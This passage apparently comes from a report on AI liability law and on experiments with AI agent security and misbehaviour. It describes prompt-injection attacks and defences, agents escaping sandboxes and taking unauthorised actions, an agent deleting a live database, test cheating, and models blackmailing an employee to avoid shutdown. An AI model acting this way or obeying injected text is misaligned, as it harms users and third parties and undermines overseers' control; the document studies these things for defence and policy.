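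### Whether advanced AI is "ultrahazardous"

American law applies strict liability to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, meaning that they can cause serious harm even when everyone is careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He would treat the development of the most capable AI in much the same way. So would Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, who points out that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most capable AI.

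Keith Porcaro published *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) within two weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming news. He started from AI companies' own statements that models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. If some risk remains whatever a company does, he argued, the company should pay for the harm, and jurors should not have to work through new research to decide what reasonable care would have been. He conceded that this approach faces a legal difficulty, because courts have traditionally used the ultrahazardous category for injuries and property damage, and the break-in involved stolen data.

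Porcaro's example is also weak because ordinary negligence may cover it. He wrote that OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in. If they are right, OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The ultrahazardous argument depends on harm that happens despite reasonable care. People who hold the alignment view expect such harm because they doubt that anyone can reliably give a highly capable model safe aims. The argument for strict liability, a conventional legal tool, is therefore strongest if the alignment view is correct.

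Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the category to people who use dangerous things and refused to extend it to people who sell them. Under the most recent Restatement, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot qualify, so AI will fit the category less well as its dangerous abilities become widespread. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which abilities count. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify. One that finds flaws in complicated software might, but one that finds them only in simple software probably does not. Ramakrishnan argues that these abilities differ only in how much risk they create, and that negligence law already takes this into account.

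*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose choosing among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation according to the type of harm.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) explains that people in this position take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often, because they expect to pay for only part of the harm.

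Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 0.1 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the benefit to society would exceed the cost by $30 million. But the developer cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so under strict liability its expected payments would fall only from $10 million to $2 million. The developer would therefore spend $50 million to save $8 million, and would be financially better off without the precaution.

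Negligence also fails here, though by a little less. A developer that took the precaution would escape liability entirely and save the $10 million that a careless developer expects to pay, but that is only a fifth of what the precaution costs. The precaution would be worthwhile only if the developer had more than $62.5 billion in assets under strict liability, or more than $50 billion under negligence.

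Economists have usually concluded from calculations like this that negligence gives judgment-proof companies more reason to take precautions than strict liability does, although Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute this in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005). In this example, the advantage matters only for developers with between $50 billion and $62.5 billion. The advantage also depends on how courts treat causation. A fifth of the disasters that a careless developer risks would have happened even with the precaution. If courts excused the developer from paying for those, carelessness would add only $8 million to its expected costs, the same as under strict liability.

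Ramakrishnan thinks the difference between strict liability and negligence matters more for the very largest harms. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might clear it for making that choice.

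Another of his examples supports negligence less than he suggests. A developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion harm. They cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and leave risks of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. But even if it were certain to lose in court after a disaster, a developer that chose the cheapest programme would expect to spend only $60 million: $10 million on safety and $50 million in damages, since it can pay no more than its $5 billion in assets. The middle programme has a lower expected total only if juries would clear a developer that adopted it more than 60 per cent of the time. The best programme always costs the developer more than the cheapest, although it would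 prevent $800 million more expected harm than the middle one for an extra $150 million.

Liability can make a struggling company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky product, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Shavell considers requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to have a minimum amount of assets. A minimum of $62.5 billion would make the precaution in the first example worthwhile under either rule, but it would shut out nearly every small developer, however careful. Compulsory insurance is another option, but insurers may refuse to cover the largest harms.

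### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Weil would collect the money earlier, from smaller accidents. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which a court can award on top of the victim's compensation. If an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for both the harm and the catastrophe it had risked.

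In the $100 billion example, suppose the careless developer has a 10 per cent chance of a near-miss, and the $50 million precaution cuts that to 2 per cent. Near-misses are 100 times as common as the disaster, so a court could charge a hundredth of $100 billion, or $1 billion, for each one. The careless developer would expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages, and the careful one $20 million. The precaution would therefore save the developer $80 million in expected damages, the same as society's gain. A company with $10 billion could also pay the $1 billion charge.

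The calculation works because the precaution reduces near-misses and disasters in the same proportion. A developer might instead find a cheap way to prevent small accidents while leaving the large risk unchanged. Weil anticipates this, and would impose the heaviest punitive damages where the steps that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. But if a dangerous system behaves well until it can do irreversible damage, there is no earlier harm for which a court could award damages. Many people who hold the alignment view worry most about this possibility.

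Courts would also have to estimate the expected harm from disasters that have never happened. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. Filan mentions that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and about $80 billion from the second, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If a jury believed an expert who put the chance of extinction at 1 in a billion, the second figure would drop to $80 million, and at 1 in a thousand it would be $80 trillion.

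Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. This is reasonable when errors are small and fall in both directions, but less reassuring when experts disagree by a factor of a million, because a few very large estimates would dominate the average and the resulting awards could be too large to collect.

Weil's plan would also require changes to American law. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages. Weil would initially treat harms above roughly $10 billion, which he gives as the limit of current insurance policies, as uninsurable. He would raise that threshold for any developer that shows it has more coverage.

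Weil thinks the main advantage of liability is that the government does not have to know how to make AI safe. Developers have most of the expertise, and large enough expected damages would give them a reason to use it. He would want a company that saw a 1 in a million chance of extinction to wait, perhaps for six months, until better tools for examining its model were available. Liability could therefore pay for alignment research as well as sandboxes.

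### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. For example, most people who ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine need the answer, but a few will use it to hurt themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such injury would have good reason to make the model refuse, even if answering did far more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if answering was unjustified.

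Weil and Shavell have both suggested subsidies to deal with this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant to AI companies would not change what a developer gains or loses by answering one more question about doses. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would, and he doubts any government could run such a detailed scheme.

Ramakrishnan's objection is persuasive for advice, teaching and ordinary software. It has less force for an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because its users did not need it to do so. He is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for egregious behaviour, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

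Weil argues that negligence law leaves a gap because courts usually ask whether a defendant took enough precautions while doing something, and rarely whether it should have done that thing at all. A driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. If a model caused harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented with current science, Weil thinks a court could not identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take.

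Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Courts have held that drug companies can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take, and a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan had found no AI developer that defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks one that did would invite punitive damages. His reply is a good one where the developer knew a serious risk remained, but it leaves jurors with a hard calculation, because the burden in Hand's formula would become everything people lose if the company does not release a general-purpose model.

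Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. A plaintiff who shows that a developer tested too little must normally also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this may be difficult because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace the link through their inner workings. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have relaxed the requirement when it would have defeated the claims of a whole class of deserving victims, most notably people with cancers caused by asbestos.

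### A wider duty and a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan does not defend current negligence law, under which a person usually has no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. If a stock trader's parrot escaped and someone lost money by following its tips, the trader would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan argues that existing doctrine treats a careless developer whose agent defrauds a stranger the same way. Customers who lost money when the retailer's agent deleted their orders would probably face a similar obstacle if they sued the agent's developer.

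He therefore wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He rejects broader duties as excessive. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, for instance, might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users had grown fond of.

In one of his harder cases, which resembles the Hugging Face break-in, an agent repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging anything, but the owner has to spend a lot of money to investigate and protect itself. In his view, tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, currently offers no compensation for this, and a court that wanted to award some would have to borrow from computer crime law.

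Ramakrishnan's other proposal would let a jury find the developer negligent solely because the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without an expert explaining what the developer did wrong. Courts already allow a similar inference for other kinds of accidents that usually happen because someone was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that victims of AI harm need this help because many of the experts who could testify for them have worked for AI companies or depend on those companies for access to models.

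Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime for a person, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. The last definition is close to the broad meaning of misalignment. Under it, a company that blamed a misaligned model would be helping to prove the victim's case. Whether "misalignment" shifts blame away from companies therefore depends partly on the liability rule courts apply.

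### The AI's act as the company's own

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, which appeared online shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, makes a more drastic proposal. The law would treat anything an AI does as if the company running it had done it. OpenAI would be in the same legal position as if the company itself had broken into Hugging Face. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The rule would also cover criminal law.

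Readers objected mainly to the part about criminal liability. One wrote that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The post's author answered that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another reader replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one offence by a junior employee, and would probably not have charged OpenAI if an employee had done what its agents did. Someone else pointed out that the employee could at least have faced prosecution and lost access to the company's equipment, while nothing comparable happens to a model.

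The proposal would also require the court to settle the dispute over misalignment. Someone would have to establish whether the retailer's agent knew that the database was live, and few logs would be enough to show that. Ramakrishnan sees no difficulty in principle in attributing intentions to an agent that can pursue goals, but he finds it much harder to say when an AI has been negligent. One option is to compare its error rate with that of careful professionals, but if most doctors already rely on the same model for a diagnosis, this largely compares the model with itself.

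There are also economic problems. If the developer ran the retailer's agent on its own servers, the developer would be liable for the deletion, and the retailer would have less reason to be careful with its credentials. A reader of the post also expected people to set up separate companies to run their AI and absorb the penalties. Such companies would be judgment-proof if they had few assets.

### Risks that companies would rather not find

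A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour creates records that may later help a victim's lawyer show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Evidence that it knew can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Market pressure has the same effect, since bad test results also damage a company's reputation. Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test their products and report problems. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious in AI because there is little regulation of this kind and society depends on developers to discover what their models might do.

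A company's incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest where it does not know how to fix what it might find. A developer that discovers a weak sandbox can repair it and later show the court that it was diligent. But if it discovers that its model tends to deceive, and it has no reliable way to remove that tendency, it must either delay the product or release it with written evidence that it knew. It may therefore prefer not to run the test. Liability could then encourage ordinary security work while discouraging some of the research that proponents of the alignment view most want.

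A reader of the no-fault proposal saw this as a reason to prefer strict liability, since evidence that a company knew about a risk should do it less damage if it pays whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem, because juries would still award more against a company that had known. Strict liability also gives companies more reason to avoid evidence about who caused a harm. Logs may reveal an attack that used a model on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Negligence gives the developer some reason to choose the safer release, because a jury might decide that publishing the model was careless, but strict liability removes that reason.

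Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule will solve the problem. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks. Weil also sees a place for this kind of oversight, as long as it does not prevent victims from suing.

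## Experiments on security controls for AI agents

A court applying Hand's formula needs to know how much a precaution would have reduced the risk. For AI agents, some of the best measurements of this reduction come from experiments on prompt injection, which hides attacks in text that a model reads.

SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query databases, is an older flaw of a similar kind. An attacker types a database command into a form on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the program's command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

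The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, explained that a language model receives its instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line telling it to approve the application, the model may obey. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give such text less weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between data and instructions.

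In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model, and to avoid using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

### Defences that train or filter the model

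*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training, filters and careful prompts could stop a determined attacker. It examined twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that proposed attacks and revised them based on how well they worked, and more than 500 people also tried to beat some of the defences in an online competition.

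Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. One marks which text in the prompt to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded against these two, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive attack. Three of the four filters that scan text for signs of an attack failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 per cent of the time.

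These attackers had ample resources, and the program attacking the filters could see how strongly each filter's score marked its attempts as suspicious. The results therefore show that someone with enough time and information can beat these defences, but not how often attackers do so in practice. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those reported by Nasr and colleagues, partly because they are shares of all attempts, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly counted the test cases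 that an attacker eventually beat.

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, which suggests that they were not running out of ideas. However, they could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers would rarely know so much.

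In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker less information. It could not see inside the agent or identify the defence, and learned only how often each attempt succeeded. A language model used that success rate to write a new attempt, for six rounds. The table shows four of the ten defences they tested, all protecting agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

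| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious instructions and keeps the rest | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tools to those the request needs, and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

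The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time with no defence, so even the filters helped. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed by a quarter to a half.

A low attack success rate may also reflect the model more than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter added to that model would have looked effective.

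### One payment, with and without separate permissions

Other researchers assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, and limit the harm those attacks can do. The best-known design is CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

Suppose an employee of the retailer tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent can read the company's email and make payments. An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the supplier, with instructions for any agent that reads it to pay a different account and forward the customer list. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email also decides what to do next. If it follows those instructions, the attacker gets the money and the list.

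CaMeL splits this work between two models and a conventional program, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program that finds the supplier's latest invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns those two values. The conventional program, called an interpreter, then carries out the plan. Because the plan has no step for forwarding a customer list, nothing in the email can make the agent forward one.

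The payment is still at risk because the second model may return the attacker's account number. To prevent this, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a rule before each tool call. The retailer could set a rule that account numbers must come from its own supplier records. The interpreter would then refuse the payment because the attacker's number came from an email, regardless of either model's output.

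The rule is inconvenient when the supplier really has changed banks, because the agent cannot pay until an employee updates the records. It also doesn't stop the agent from paying a false amount, so the retailer might cap automatic payments or ask an employee to confirm large ones.

David C passes on a simpler version of the same idea, which is that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing material from that person. A stranger who emails the retailer cannot make payments from its account, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either.

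Vague requests are harder to protect. If the employee says "deal with whatever is in the inbox", the planning model cannot write the steps in advance, because they depend on the contents of the emails. Ma and colleagues found that such tasks were also the most exposed. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside material, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for two groups of more precise requests. Filters do badly on vague tasks because an attacker can make the harmful request look like ordinary work.

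### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the guarantee that an agent uses its tools only as set out in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. The retailer's agent deleted the live database without any outsider's involvement, and a planning model that behaved the same way could have included the deletion in its plan. A rule against deleting live data would still have stopped it. CaMeL's rules can therefore restrain a misaligned model, but its separation of instructions from data protects only against text from outsiders.

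According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Later tests by Ma and colleagues confirmed the security, rating CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but on four of their five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks.

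Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effects on security and task completion with five models working in teams of agents. On an adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a search result shows that an extra step is needed, an ordinary agent can take it, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated it.

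A calculation in the style of Hand's formula shows when CaMeL's protection justifies the loss of completed tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Using the average figures, CaMeL would lose 216 completed tasks in every 1,000 and prevent 0.127 successful attacks. It would be worthwhile only if the damage from a successful attack were more than about 1,700 times the value of a completed task. If paying an invoice automatically saves $5 of staff time, the threshold is $8,500. The loss from a fraudulent payment could easily exceed that, though the loss from a hijacked restaurant search probably would not.

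For the two strongest models, the threshold would be about $90,000. CaMeL reduces their task completion less than it does for weaker models, but it also prevents fewer successful attacks, because only 1.5 per cent and 0 per cent of attacks on them succeeded without it. This estimate probably understates CaMeL's value, because the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score does not make it immune to attackers who adapt. But they ran CaMeL without any rules about values, so a rule like the retailer's would block some genuine payments in addition to the losses they measured.

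They also found that the guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. One agent may correctly treat a customer's message as untrusted and pass a summary of it to a second agent. The second agent treats everything from the first as its user's instruction, so an attack in the summary now has the user's authority. This is the kind of accident Leveson described, since each agent works as designed. To prevent it, the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but the change reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

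Agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan before any model read the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance. An attacker could still mislead the model that reads the screen and so make the agent take a harmful branch of its own plan.

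Rules about data values also help less when an agent acts by clicking on a screen. A rule can check who will receive a payment, but a click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, and the interpreter cannot determine which from the coordinates.

### Least privilege

Companies can also limit an agent's access with a less strict design than CaMeL. Progent, another defence that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts an agent to the tool calls that the user's request appears to need. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4 per cent with no defence. Across the models tested, Progent lowered the task completion rate by no more than 7 percentage points. It is less secure than CaMeL but prevents far less useful work, so it may be the better choice for many businesses.

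Least privilege also means limiting how long an agent has access. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026 for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities, recommends limited permissions and credentials that expire quickly and that operators can revoke. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The drawback of tight permissions is that someone has to decide what each job needs, and an agent that meets an unexpected problem has to stop and ask for more access.

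### Isolation and outbound limits

The technology news site The Stack reported a July 2026 talk in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, compared the main options for isolating an agent's code. Running the code directly on a computer is fastest, but the code interacts with the operating system's kernel, or core, and a flaw there could give it control of the machine. Containers restrict what the code can see and how much of the machine it can use, but they still share the machine's kernel. Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, small virtual computers that each have their own kernel. He said they made escape much harder, though still possible, and that security should come before speed.

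Even a strong sandbox fails if agents can escape through a service it lets them reach. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that the company had deliberately let them use, according to The Stack. Jason Keirstead, a security executive the site interviewed, thought the agents should have had to ask a person or another agent for software packages. This would close the escape route but slow every job that needed a new package.

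Outbound limits control which other computers an agent can contact. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what an attacker could do with the same tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI ran no comparison group with restricted access, so the result doesn't show how many of these actions a given limit would have prevented.

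AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its testing. The internet restrictions may also make future tests less realistic, since a test without open internet access is weaker evidence of what an attacker with access could do.

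Engineers can also overlook a network connection. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the security company Check Point found that a ChatGPT sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed another kind of network request, which could carry data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and SANS ISC reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Human approval

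Experiments have produced less evidence about human approval, but the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran suggests how it can fail. An attack usually counted as successful only if it left no sign of itself in the agent's final message to the user, and more than 8,600 attempts succeeded. An employee who approved work based on the agent's own summary would therefore miss many attacks. Agents also log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

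Approval should work better when each request covers one action and the payment system itself supplies the details. An employee who sees "$4,200 to an account not in your supplier records" has a real chance of noticing the fraud. But if the agent makes 200 payments a day and each check takes a minute, the checks take more than three hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that reviewers will approve everything then becomes serious. Asking only about new accounts and large sums would take less time, but a patient attacker could keep each theft below the limit.

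### Stronger attackers and stronger agents

Surviving a test shows only that a defence resists the attacks people tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that when a defence passes an evaluation, the evaluation has only failed to prove it broken. In the AutoDojo tests, for example, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones, even though the attacker had very little information.

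Because CaMeL's planning model never reads the attacker's text, its guarantee holds however persuasive the attacker is, as long as the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the present version can lose track of a value's origin when untrusted data influences the value indirectly. A more capable attacker would be more likely to find and use gaps like this.

In the prompt-injection experiments, the adversary is an outsider who tricks a cooperative model. People who hold the alignment view worry more about a model that tries to get round the controls itself, and a defence's success against malicious emails is weak evidence that it would stop such a model. The evidence on agents trying to escape is less reassuring, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that recent models more often get round weak simulated sandboxes.

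In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Ritika Verma argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. A company with strong sandboxes and poor monitoring could go months without an alarm and not know whether its agents had stopped trying to get out or had found an unmonitored way out.

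Greater capability also favours the conventional tools in one way, because better models write better plans. This is probably why CaMeL reduced task completion less for the two strongest models than for the average model. If that continues, companies will lose fewer completed tasks by adopting strict designs, just as weak sandboxes become less safe.

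## Experiments on why AI agents misbehave

Other experiments leave out the attacker used in the prompt-injection tests and study what agents do on their own. Ordinary reliability engineering should reduce the agents' failures if they are mostly scattered errors, but training is a more likely cause if the agents keep failing in the same direction.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, introduced a measure called error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

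error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time it tries a question, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Suppose the retailer asks three agents how many orders it lost, and the true number is 100.

| Agent's answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
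| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 110 half the time | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |

The first two agents are equally inaccurate, but the retailer could correct only the second by averaging many of its answers. Averaging also has little use when an agent acts on the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

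On every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

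### The comparison with industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such accidents would fit the view that conventional tools can address AI failures, since engineers already design plants to survive an inattentive operator.

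However, the researchers want more alignment research to address reward hacking and badly specified goals. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. The retailer's agent may be such a case. The experiments mostly used tasks with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about the kind of failure that most concerns people who hold the alignment view.

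In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model that almost never fails can score close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best and too weak to support predictions about superintelligence.

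Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied under RobertM's post. He apologised for an accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, but defended the inference. He argued that trends measured in small systems have often continued in large ones, and said he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. He added that a model's deception would show up as bias, because the model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

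A deceptive model would show up this way only if the experiment gave it a reason to misbehave. The result also depends on what the researchers record. Suppose the retailer's agent always cheats to make the test pass, but deletes the database in some runs and rewrites the test in others. Its behavior would look inconsistent if the researchers recorded which files it changed, but perfectly consistent if they recorded whether it cheated.

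*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter might therefore come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test to find the causes of individual failures. Researchers would repeat the important instruction immediately before the harmful step. At the retailer, they would remind the agent about live customer data just before the deletion. If the agent then stopped, it had probably lost track of the instruction. Researchers would also give the agent a chance to look for missing information. Only failures that persisted despite both changes would point to the model's values. The author expects few such failures,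 but had not run the test.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, a model working as a company's agent learned from an email that an employee who stood in the way of the model's goal was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee over the affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

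Anthropic later investigated two possible causes of this behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or the model might have picked it up earlier, while learning to predict text, and safety training had failed to remove it. Anthropic concluded that the second was largely responsible. Nearly all of its alignment training at the time used ordinary chat conversations, in which the model had no tools. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving.

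Anthropic then varied the training. Training on examples of a model resisting temptation in scenes much like the tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though in those the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice.

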